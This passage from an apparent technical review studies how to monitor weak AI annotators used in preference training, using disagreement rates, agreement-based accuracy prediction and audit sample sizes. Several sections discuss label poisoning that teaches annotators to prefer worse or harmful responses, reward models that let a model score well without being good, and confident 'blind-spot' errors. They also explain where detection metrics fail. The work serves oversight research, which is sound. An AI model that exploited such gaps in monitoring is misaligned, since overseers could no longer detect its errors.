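Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and those labels would give the error rate directly. They also found that groups of networks were worse calibrated on images where their members disagreed more, even when the images resembled the training data. M is therefore least trustworthy when disagreement is high, which is when a team most needs it. Jiang and colleagues added the point about circularity to the final version of their paper. They had proved that M equals the error rate on average if the networks are calibrated, but had not shown why trained networks should be calibrated. In their own tests on images in a new style, M often matched the error rate, but it didn't for pretrained networks that had learned from photographs and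 then classified sketches.

Poisoning could badly break calibration. If reversed labels teach every copy the same wrong rule, the copies might still split 80 to 20, but in favour of the worse response. The error rate then rises from 32 to 68 percent while M stays at 32. Unlike D, M also has an expected ceiling of 50 percent, because two copies disagree on a pair with probability 2v(1 − v). M therefore cannot reveal that an annotator does worse than chance. Afzali and colleagues trained three annotators at each poisoning ratio, and comparing those three with one another might have given no warning even as D rose.

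### Accuracy on changed data

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoid assuming that M equals the error rate. They look instead at how agreement changes between familiar and new data. A team using their method trains several models and measures the accuracy of each on familiar data, where it has labels. It then measures how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the new data, and plots one against the other on a rescaled axis. On six of their eight main datasets the points formed a nearly straight line, and accuracy followed almost the same line. The team can therefore fit the line to agreement, without labels for the new data, and use it to predict accuracy:

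$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is used for the rescaling. For pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. A model that is right on 90 percent of clear pictures has a rescaled accuracy of 1.28. The line converts this to 0.88, which corresponds to 81 percent accuracy on foggy pictures. The line through the true accuracies gives 80 percent.

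Where such a line existed, the predictions were off by at most about two points on average. On images of cancer tissue, accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Agreement formed no line there either, so a team would have known not to trust the method. Poor calibration need not ruin the method, since agreement can still put models in the right order when it gets their level of accuracy wrong. *ODP-Bench*, a 2025 comparison of ways to predict accuracy, reports that plain agreement achieved a rank correlation of 0.979 between predicted and true performance on one image dataset and 0.926 on another, although calibration was much worse on the first.

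The theory gives less reason to trust the predicted level. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved that, in a simplified network, the two lines can have the same slope but different intercepts, which would bias the predictions. Whether there is a line at all can depend on which random choices the models share.

That matters for weak annotators, which usually start from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested copies of small language models, including OPT-125M, one of the annotators Afzali and colleagues used. The table shows the average percentage error of the predictions on three kinds of new text.

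| What differed between copies | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | How two sentences relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Copies that began with the same last layer agreed too much on new text. A weak annotator's old last layer is replaced with a new scoring layer, which a team could start from different random weights in each copy. Mixing models from different pretrained families worked too, with errors of 0.4 to 6.6 percent on six language datasets. Using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate gave errors of 23 to 27 percent on the four question-answering sets. The method was unreliable for models without fine-tuning, and none of these tasks involved preferences.

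The method also relies on correct labels for the familiar data. If the labelled set is poisoned and the familiar test data comes from the same source, accuracy on that data measures how well the annotators reproduce the poison, and the line would predict how well they reproduce it on new prompts.

### Tests on current kinds of language model

Patterns of agreement can be a good guide to models' reliability when the models err differently. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of nine small language models from their answers alone, using the same type of algorithm as Dawid and Skene. On 1,560 questions, weighting the models by these estimates did about as well as using weights fitted to the correct answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) instead measures how improbable one model's answer is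 under a second model, with the aim of catching answers that are wrong even though the first model is confident.

But language models often make the same mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

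A single model's agreement with itself is no better a guarantee that its answers are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of runs, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those runs. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. These models date from 2025, so newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but the comparison shows that a model can be more consistent without being more accurate.

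Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without labels. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true.

The proof misses consistent mistakes, such as accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller" when the opposite is true. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percent false. The natural equivalent for preference pairs is to swap the order of the responses and see whether a judge changes its choice. This test would miss the mistakes of an annotator that scores each response separately, because its choice doesn't depend on the order.

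### An alarm that uses only logic

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm for AI judges makes no assumption about how errors arise. It checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet a required accuracy. If no key would, at least one judge falls short of it.

The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors each decided whether response A was better, response B was better or the two were tied.

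| | Authors: A | Authors: B | Authors: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: A** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **GPT-4: B** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **GPT-4: tie** | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

Suppose each grader must be right on at least 70 percent of the true As, 70 percent of the true Bs and 70 percent of the true ties.

1. The authors answered A only four times, so they were right on at most four As. That is 70 percent or more only if the key contains no more than five As.
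2. GPT-4 answered B ten times, which allows at most 14 Bs.
3. The authors answered "tie" three times, which allows at most four ties.
4. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons. No key works, so the alarm sounds.

The alarm does not show whether GPT-4 or the authors fell short, because whichever side's answers were used as the key, that side would pass and the other would fail.

Based on the counts, the alarm sounds only when the requirement is above two-thirds, not already at 50 percent as Corrada-Emmanuel writes. With a key of six As, 15 Bs and four ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind. Both did much worse when judged by the votes of other human experts: GPT-4 was right on 25 percent of the As, and the authors were right on 14 percent of the ties. An alarm set at 50 percent should therefore have stayed silent even though both graders had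 failed. The alarm never sounds when all the judges meet the requirement, but it can miss serious failures.

For preference pairs without ties, the logic reduces to the earlier limit on the sum of two error rates. If two raters must each be right on at least 80 percent of pairs, the alarm sounds only when they disagree on more than 40 percent of them.

This calculation can also treat the human labels as one more rater that may be inaccurate. Suppose two annotators disagree with each other on 5 percent of pairs, and each disagrees with the human labels on 45 percent. The two annotators alone don't trigger the alarm, but adding the human labels does. Either the human labels or both annotators must then be less than 80 percent accurate, but the disagreement rates can't establish which. The alarm also can't detect a mistake that the annotators and the human labels all share.

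### Judges that share a standard

A group of judges can also agree because they share a standard that may differ from the one people use. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 AI judges. Its clearest evidence comes from only five of them, which scored answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people had independently scored each of the 1,182 answers, so the researchers could compare agreement among judges with agreement among people. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

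| Quality scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. A team without human scores might have concluded that the judges were as good as a human panel. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. But this is only one quality, so being verifiable may not fully explain the smaller gap.

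Adding judges raises their correlation with human scores, but the gains level off. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of two people's scores and reported the results as angles. On linguistic acceptability, these convert to correlations of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges, and, by extrapolation, 0.40 for an unlimited number. A single person reached 0.43, only slightly higher, but a standard formula implies that a large panel of people would reach about 0.73 if the people are interchangeable and their errors are independent. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which proposes a way to weight AI judges by their reliability, also warns that better agreement does not show that shared biases have gone.

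Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger gap when judges chose between two answers to medical questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.445 among judges and 0.128 between judges and the human labels. The benchmark merges its human labels into a single set, so we can't tell how well people would have agreed with each other, and noisy labels may explain part of the gap. The gap also varied by language in the study of everyday answers, where the correlation between judges exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

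Most of these judges worked from written instructions, but a weak annotator is trained on human labels, which might bring its judgments closer to people's. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human labels for the medical questions, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.13, which is still low.

### What human labels add

Human labels are most useful where models agree, because comparing the models can't reveal errors they share. In the experiments of Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate reader's errors, and the other reader shared the rest. A team that asks people to check only the pairs on which two annotators disagree would miss those shared errors.

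Human experts can also show that raters have misunderstood their task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They built a simple model of each person's choices and compared it with a model of safety experts' labels. Some raters had judged the whole conversation, including the user's harmful messages, instead of only the AI's reply. Others considered it unsafe for the AI to change the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions had left unclear. In a separate test on a safety dataset, pairs of AI annotators disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of items. Comparing AI annotators can find such items, but only someone who knows what the policy is meant to achieve can decide how to label them.

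*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) emphasises that any estimate from unlabelled data needs assumptions, and its method learns from both labelled and unlabelled data. Even a modest number of human labels can test an assumption such as calibration, provided that those labels do not have the fault being investigated.

When independent human labels are available, M and D together are more informative than either alone. If a team trains several copies of its annotator and both rates rise, the copies may have learned too little to give stable answers. If D rises while M stays flat, unstable training is an unlikely cause. Either the copies have all moved away from the human labels in the same direction, as they might after poisoning, or the audit labels have changed.

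## Does a lower rate mean a better-aligned model?

A lower rate does not reliably mean a better-aligned model. Afzali and colleagues found that strong models trained on labels that barely matched the human ones scored about as well as models trained on the human labels. The strong model also depends on things that D does not measure, such as its training method and starting point.

### Weak labels against human labels

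Afzali and colleagues trained strong models on the same pool of pairs with three sets of labels. The first set was the original human labels. The second came from an annotator trained with Tao and Li's older method, and its labels all counted equally. The third came from an annotator trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its labels counted in proportion to its confidence. The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, averaged over four strong models in each family, from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

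| Source of labels | D | GRA of OPT-13B | Average GRA, OPT models | Average GRA, Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Older annotator, unweighted | 47–48% | 56.7% | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| Bradley-Terry annotator, weighted | 36–37% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 73.1% |

A lower D does not always mean a better model. Human labels have a D of zero by definition, but five of the eight strong models scored higher with labels from the older annotator, which matched the human choice on only about 52 percent of pairs.

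D also stays the same when one annotator supervises several strong models, but GRA varies. With weighted labels from the same Qwen annotator, GRA ranged from 63.3 percent for a strong model with 1.5 billion parameters to 80.6 percent for one with 14 billion.

In their main comparison, Afzali and colleagues let the human-label pipeline use human labels for the whole dataset. The weighted pipeline used only the 30 percent in the labelled set and still did better on average over four test sets, with a GRA of 68.8 against 66.4 percent for OPT-1.3B and 70.6 against 65.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The one exception was OPT-1.3B on the mixed HH-RLHF data, where the human-label pipeline scored two points higher.

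It is odd that labels so close to chance worked. The annotator may have consistently favored some feature, such as a certain style, that the gold reward model also scored highly. Or the 52 percent figure may not apply to the labels used to train the strong models. Afzali and colleagues say they measured the annotator's accuracy by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two responses, but labelled the data by comparing how much training had raised each probability. These two rules can pick different responses, since a short response usually has a higher probability than a long one, regardless of quality.

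### A better annotator or better weights?

For OPT-13B, as in the poisoning experiment, the two pipelines differ in both the annotator and the weights, so the rise from 56.7 to 61.3 percent does not show that a lower D helped.

One could separate the two by comparing unweighted labels from both annotators. Afzali and colleagues report the necessary figures for two strong models, but in different places and with different results for human labels.

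| Strong model | Older annotator | Human labels, same results | Bradley-Terry annotator, unweighted | Human labels, same results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 66.7% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 71.1% | 63.2% | 61.8% |

By raw score, the annotator with the lower D appears to have produced worse strong models, but relative to human labels in the same set of results, it produced better ones. Its labels beat human labels by about 1.5 points for both models, while the older annotator's labels lost by 4.8 points for one model and won by 0.9 for the other. The scores for human labels differ by seven to nine points between the two sets of results, for what appears to be the same training on the same data. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, so these results cannot settle whether a lower D helps.

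### Noise, referees and starting points

Each figure in the main comparison comes from a single training run. To estimate noise, Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts into three parts and scored each model on each part. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF, GRA averaged 56.9 percent with human labels (standard deviation 4.4 points) and 60.8 percent with weighted labels (standard deviation 3.0 points). If the parts are treated as independent, the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of about three points. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, because all three parts test the same trained model.

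The overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison. Afzali and colleagues made 18 comparisons between the sources of labels, using three datasets, three training losses and two strong models. Weighted labels did better than human labels in 17 of them. Unweighted labels from the older annotator did better in ten and worse in eight, so they were roughly as good as human labels by this measure.

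The results were less favourable when Afzali and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the finished models. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response in 43.9 percent of cases with human labels, 44.6 percent with the older annotator's labels and 51.9 percent with weighted labels. The order is about the same as for GRA, but two of the three figures are below 50 percent. With identity preference optimization, an alternative to the DPO loss, the two measures also gave different orders. The older annotator's labels scored 4.6 points above human labels on GRA, but 10.2 points below them when GPT-4 was the judge.

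The GPT-4 figures may not measure the same thing as GRA. Afzali and colleagues describe them as comparisons with the model before preference training, but the prompt they print is for comparing the evaluated model's response with the one labelled better in the dataset.

A more basic problem is that GRA measures each strong model's progress from its own starting point. That starting point depends on the source of labels, because the model first learns to imitate the responses marked as better. Suppose a model that imitates the human choices gets an average gold reward of 2.0, and one that imitates the weak annotator's choices gets 1.5. If preference training then raises the first model's reward by 0.5 and the second's by 0.8, the second will probably have the higher GRA, although its final reward is lower (2.3 against 2.5).

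Afzali and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by comparing the finished models with each other. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on weighted labels got a higher gold reward than the one trained on human labels for more than half the prompts on each of four datasets. The advantage of weighted labels therefore doesn't depend on the starting points. The researchers did not run this test for the older annotator, so the finding that near-chance labels are as good as human ones might still depend on the starting points.

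### Accurate reward models as teachers

Research on reward models covers a wider range of accuracies. A reward model scores responses much as a weak annotator does, but its scores are usually used for reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses and learns to write more like the ones that score well.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Most of it asks them to pick the one good response out of four, so chance is 25 percent. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The reward models that did worst on the benchmark tended to produce worse language models. But those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that averaged about 60 on the tasks, roughly what DPO achieved with the same preference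 data.

If weak annotators follow the same pattern, a very high D would be a bad sign, but a difference between two moderate values would mean little. We can't convert a benchmark score into a D, so we can't tell from these results where the levelling-off would begin.

Benchmark scores predicted results much better when the reward model only had to choose among finished responses than when it was used for training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Training results are harder to predict because they also depend on the model being trained. When the reward model and the language model had different starting points, the trained model did much worse, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score.

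The experiments with weak annotators show no such penalty. Afzali and colleagues found that OPT-13B scored 61.3 percent on HH-RLHF with weighted labels from an OPT annotator and 62.5 percent with labels from a Qwen one. Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.6 percent with a Qwen annotator and 79.7 percent with an OPT one. The penalty may be specific to reinforcement learning.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

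A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the responses the language model currently gives to a prompt.

Suppose a language model gives three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, equally often. A is the best and C the worst. Two reward models score the responses as follows.

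| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Score of B | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Score of C | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push towards a response equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For A, the best response, that is ⅓ × 0.01 with the first reward model and ⅓ × 0.5 with the second, so the second pushes the language model towards A 50 times as hard, even though it is less accurate.

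Multiplying every score by 50 would solve the problem here, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low on that scale if a reward model gives clearly different scores to responses in general but similar scores to the ones this particular language model writes. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one language model and poorly for training another.

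Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. However accurate the reward model is, the bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so lowering the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

They also tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a high-quality reward model as the true standard. One of their teachers was a copy of that standard with the gaps between scores compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Five others, trained on preference data, ranked 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own responses correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate teacher raised the true reward much more slowly than these five did.

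After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the teacher's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because these figures come from only a few teachers, including one designed to be accurate but slow.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an inaccurate teacher, the language model eventually learns to produce responses that score well without being good. Razin and colleagues found that, in longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate teachers and could even fall.

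The result applies to a weak annotator only if its scores guide reinforcement learning. DPO ignores the gaps between the annotator's scores unless it weights preference pairs by confidence.

### Training on unreliable feedback

Label quality still matters. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found that unreliable labels can remove almost all the benefit of preference training.

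Some of the experiments used school maths problems and database queries, where a program can check the answers. A small model wrote example solutions, and a larger one learned to imitate them. Then, in each of several rounds, the larger model wrote pairs of new solutions, a small annotator chose the better one in each pair, and the larger model trained on those choices with DPO.

Imitation made the larger model more accurate than the small one whose solutions it had copied. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the annotator on the maths problems with a perfect judge, DPO improved the same starting model.

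The experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence that label quality matters than GRA's comparison of weak and human labels, because only the source of the labels changed and the answers could be checked. But it tested only large differences in error rate, comparing labels from a perfect judge, which has an error rate of zero, with unreliable labels and an even mixture of the two. It did not test whether a difference of a few points matters.

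The experiments suggest why bad labels are so damaging. With perfect labels, a low β (the DPO setting that holds the model near its starting point) worked best because it allowed large improvements. With unreliable labels, a low β let the model learn the annotator's mistakes, and only a high β gave any gain. But a high β also prevented the large changes needed to unlearn errors from the imitation stage.

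The proposed solution, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of labels to revise the example solutions. The annotator compares each example solution with a new one written by a model that has not seen that example. If the annotator prefers the new solution, it replaces the old one, with at most 15 percent of the examples replaced per round. A fresh copy of the larger model then learns to imitate the revised set.

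Suppose the new solution would correct a mistake in 30 of 100 examples and introduce a mistake in 20. An annotator that chooses correctly 70 percent of the time accepts 21 of the corrections and 6 of the new mistakes, a net gain of 15 correct solutions. Ye and colleagues write that the data improve as long as the annotator is right more than half the time. That is true if the new solutions would correct at least as many mistakes as they introduce.

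Refinement beat DPO in all four settings that used small models as supervisors. So the same annotator, with the same D, can be useful with one training method and nearly useless with another.

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write an answer to an everyday instruction and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. Refinement again did better than DPO, but the results looked most like those with bad examples and reliable comparisons, probably because short answers are easy to compare even in a hurry.

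Afzali and colleagues' strong models improved with a weak annotator. The results may differ from Ye and colleagues' because the annotators judged different kinds of responses. Afzali and colleagues' main experiments used pairs from a fixed dataset, like the ones the annotator had learned from, while Ye and colleagues had the annotator judge new responses from the larger model. Weak annotators also did badly when Afzali and colleagues tried that.

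### When disagreement with the annotator is an improvement

D cannot predict the strong model's quality, partly because the strong model does not simply copy its annotator. Misfit, the disagreement between the two after training, can be a good sign. If the annotator's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the strong model may not learn them and may give the right answer instead.

For choices between two responses, the formula that relates D to the gap between the annotator's and the human's error rates also works for misfit. If e_w is the annotator's error rate, m the misfit and u the share of mismatches between the two models on which the strong model is right, the strong model's error rate is

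$$e_s = e_w + m(1-2u)$$

Misfit, the rate at which the strong model disagrees with its weak annotator, does not by itself determine the strong model's error rate. Suppose the annotator is wrong on 35 percent of pairs and the strong model disagrees with it on 10 percent. The strong model's error rate is 29 percent if it is right in four-fifths of those disagreements, but 41 percent if it is right in only a fifth of them.

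Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that misfit guarantees an improvement under certain conditions. Their result is about models that predict numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. Write E_w for the annotator's error, E_s for the strong model's and F for the misfit, measured in the same way. Then

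$$E_s \le E_w - F$$

In the geometric proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and the points the strong model can reach are assumed to form a region without dents or holes. The truth lies inside this region, and the annotator usually lies outside. Training moves the strong model to the point in the region closest to the annotator. At that point, the lines to the annotator and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the annotator to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the annotator to the trained model plus the squared distance from the trained model to the truth.

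The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit in simulations and on three datasets of molecular properties. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theory to the loss normally used for classification, which is closer to preference labelling.

However, a team can interpret misfit only if it already knows which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the trained model had lost. The same happened without a swap when both models were pretrained on little data, because the larger one then represented the task less well.

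Poisoning may also conflict with the reasoning behind the conditions. In the theory, the strong model improves on the annotator because it cannot reproduce some of the annotator's mistakes, but a rule such as "prefer the harmful response" is easy for a strong model to learn. A poisoned annotator could therefore have low misfit and pass on nearly all its errors. None of these experiments tested this.

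Charikar and colleagues suggest using the result to choose among strong models. A team with several annotators could train a strong model on each one's labels and keep the model with the lowest E_w − F. On data about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight models. But the true error was higher than E_w − F for all eight, so the strict guarantee did not hold. The rule also requires knowing each annotator's own error, which for preference labels means collecting human labels on an audit sample. In effect, the rule corrects a figure like D for what the strong model did not learn.

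### Confident errors where the annotator was unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, start from a bound that needs no assumption about which model is better:

$$E_s \le \left(\sqrt{E_w} + \sqrt{F}\right)^2$$

This bound follows from the same triangle rule as the earlier limits on D. With an annotator error of 0.09 and a misfit of 0.04, the strong model's error could be as high as 0.25, whereas the result of Charikar and colleagues would guarantee 0.05 or less. Without their conditions, more misfit only widens the range of possible errors.

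Osooli and colleagues then looked for cases where the strong model is confidently wrong on pairs the annotator was unsure about. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure does not require intent to deceive. They score each model's confidence in the human's choice from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and lower values mean the model prefers the other response. In the main analysis, a pair counts as a blind-spot error if the strong model's score is below 0.25 and the annotator's is between 0.25 and 0.75.

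They trained annotators on human labels and strong models on the annotators' labels, using either imitation or reinforcement learning at each step. With two datasets, this makes eight settings.

| Dataset | Annotator's training | Strong model's training | Variance of strong model's confidence | Blind-spot share of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.014 | 0.2% |
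| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 0.016 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.088 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.050 | 7.3% |

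The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the risk bound. Dropping the most extreme setting lowers the 0.93 only to 0.89. But eight settings are very few, and Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory. Each dataset has only four settings, with a rank correlation of 0.8 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.6 on HH-RLHF. All the models also come from the Llama family.

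Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because a strong model can make many blind-spot errors only if its confidence scores are widely spread. If the scores centre on 0.5 with a variance of 0.014 (a standard deviation of about 0.12), they would rarely fall below 0.25. With a variance of 0.088 (a standard deviation of about 0.30), scores below 0.25 are common.

The results on HH-RLHF show that variance alone is not enough. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, the setting with the imitation-trained annotator had lower variance than the setting with the annotator trained by reinforcement learning (0.041 against 0.050), but more than twice the share of blind-spot errors. The order was the same at every other reported confidence threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotator trained by reinforcement learning led to far more blind-spot errors than the one trained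 by imitation. The pattern seems to depend on where each annotator is unsure, which varies with its training and with the dataset.

D gives little information about this kind of failure. When the annotator is unsure about a pair, its choice is often close to random, so about half of these pairs may be mismatches regardless of what the strong model later does with them. Confidence weighting might help by reducing the influence of such pairs, but Osooli and colleagues did not test it, and they did not show that lowering the variance reduces blind-spot errors. The variance also can't be measured until the strong model has been trained, which is too late for the early warning that is D's main advantage.

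## How would a team run the rate as an alarm?

A team would compute D on a regular schedule, compare it with a baseline from a period when it trusted its labels, and investigate when the difference is too large to be chance. None of the studies covered so far used D this way, so the procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence about D, standard quality-control methods and arithmetic with invented examples. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that clinicians audit an AI judge's verdicts and chart how often they disagree with it.

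In outline, the team would:

1. Have people who labelled none of the training data label an audit sample.
2. Measure D over a trusted period to get a baseline.
3. Set an upper and a lower limit, since biased labels can also make D fall.
4. Track D by topic and count confident disagreements separately.
5. Hold back the strong model's training after an alarm until it has found the cause.

### Labelling the audit sample

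The audit labellers must be independent because D may not rise if they share a bias with the people who labelled the training data. Hiring different people may not be enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which checks of agreement among those raters would miss. The paper does not test this hypothesis, but a simple precaution is to hire the audit labellers through a different company, with different working conditions. The audit labellers still need the same instructions as the original labellers, since different instructions can raise D even when every label is sound. They also shouldn't see the annotator's choice, because suggestions from an AI can sway people's labels.

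The audit labellers' standards may change over time too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this problem. A team could mix some old pairs with well-established answers into each new batch and check whether the labellers still choose the same responses.

For routine monitoring, one label per pair is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 20 percent of pairs. Taking the majority of three labels cuts this to about 10 percent if the labellers' errors are independent. A change in the annotator then has a larger effect on the disagreement rate D, so the team needs about 43 percent fewer pairs to detect it, but each pair costs three times as much to label.

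Pairs from the same conversation carry less information than pairs from separate conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times what the usual formula gave. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as many questions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared replies at each turn of a conversation, so a team should sample only one pair per conversation.

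### How many pairs to label

The usual convention is to accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and to want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change. To compare D in two separate samples, the number of pairs needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[D_1(1-D_1) + D_2(1-D_2)]}{(D_2-D_1)^2}$$

where D₁ and D₂ are the rates before and after the change. The software library that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes includes this calculation.

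| D before | D after | Pairs in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38.3% | 21,800 |
| 37% | 39% | 9,200 |
| 37% | 42% | 1,500 |
| 37% | 47% | 380 |
| 13% | 15% | 4,700 |
| 13% | 18% | 820 |

By the flip-rate formula, random mistakes in 5 percent of the audit labels would raise the disagreement rate by 1.3 points. Detecting that rise would take two samples with a combined total of about twice the 21,000 labels in Afzali and colleagues' whole labelled set for HH-RLHF. Even a two-point rise would take 18,400 labels. A team that can afford only a couple of thousand audit labels should expect to detect only rises of about five points or more.

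Comparing two annotators on the same pairs is much cheaper. If a share c of the pairs change status, from match to mismatch or the reverse, then detecting a change of δ in the disagreement rate takes about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(c-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. With c at 10 percent and δ at two points, this is about 2,000. McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, compares the changes in each direction. If 120 of the 2,000 pairs become mismatches and 80 become matches, the difference is 40 pairs with a standard error of √200, or about 14, so it is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The conventional limit is 1.96.

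The team may need human labels for only the 200 pairs on which the two annotators differ, rather than all 2,000. With two possible choices and a fixed human label, a pair changes status only when the annotators choose differently, so c equals M, the disagreement between the annotators, which the team can measure without human labels. The other 1,800 pairs add equally to both annotators' mismatches and cancel out when the team compares the two.

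This shortcut shows whether the new annotator matches people less often than the old one did, but not whether the old one was sound. It also can't detect a change in the prompts or in the audit labellers.

### Baseline and limits

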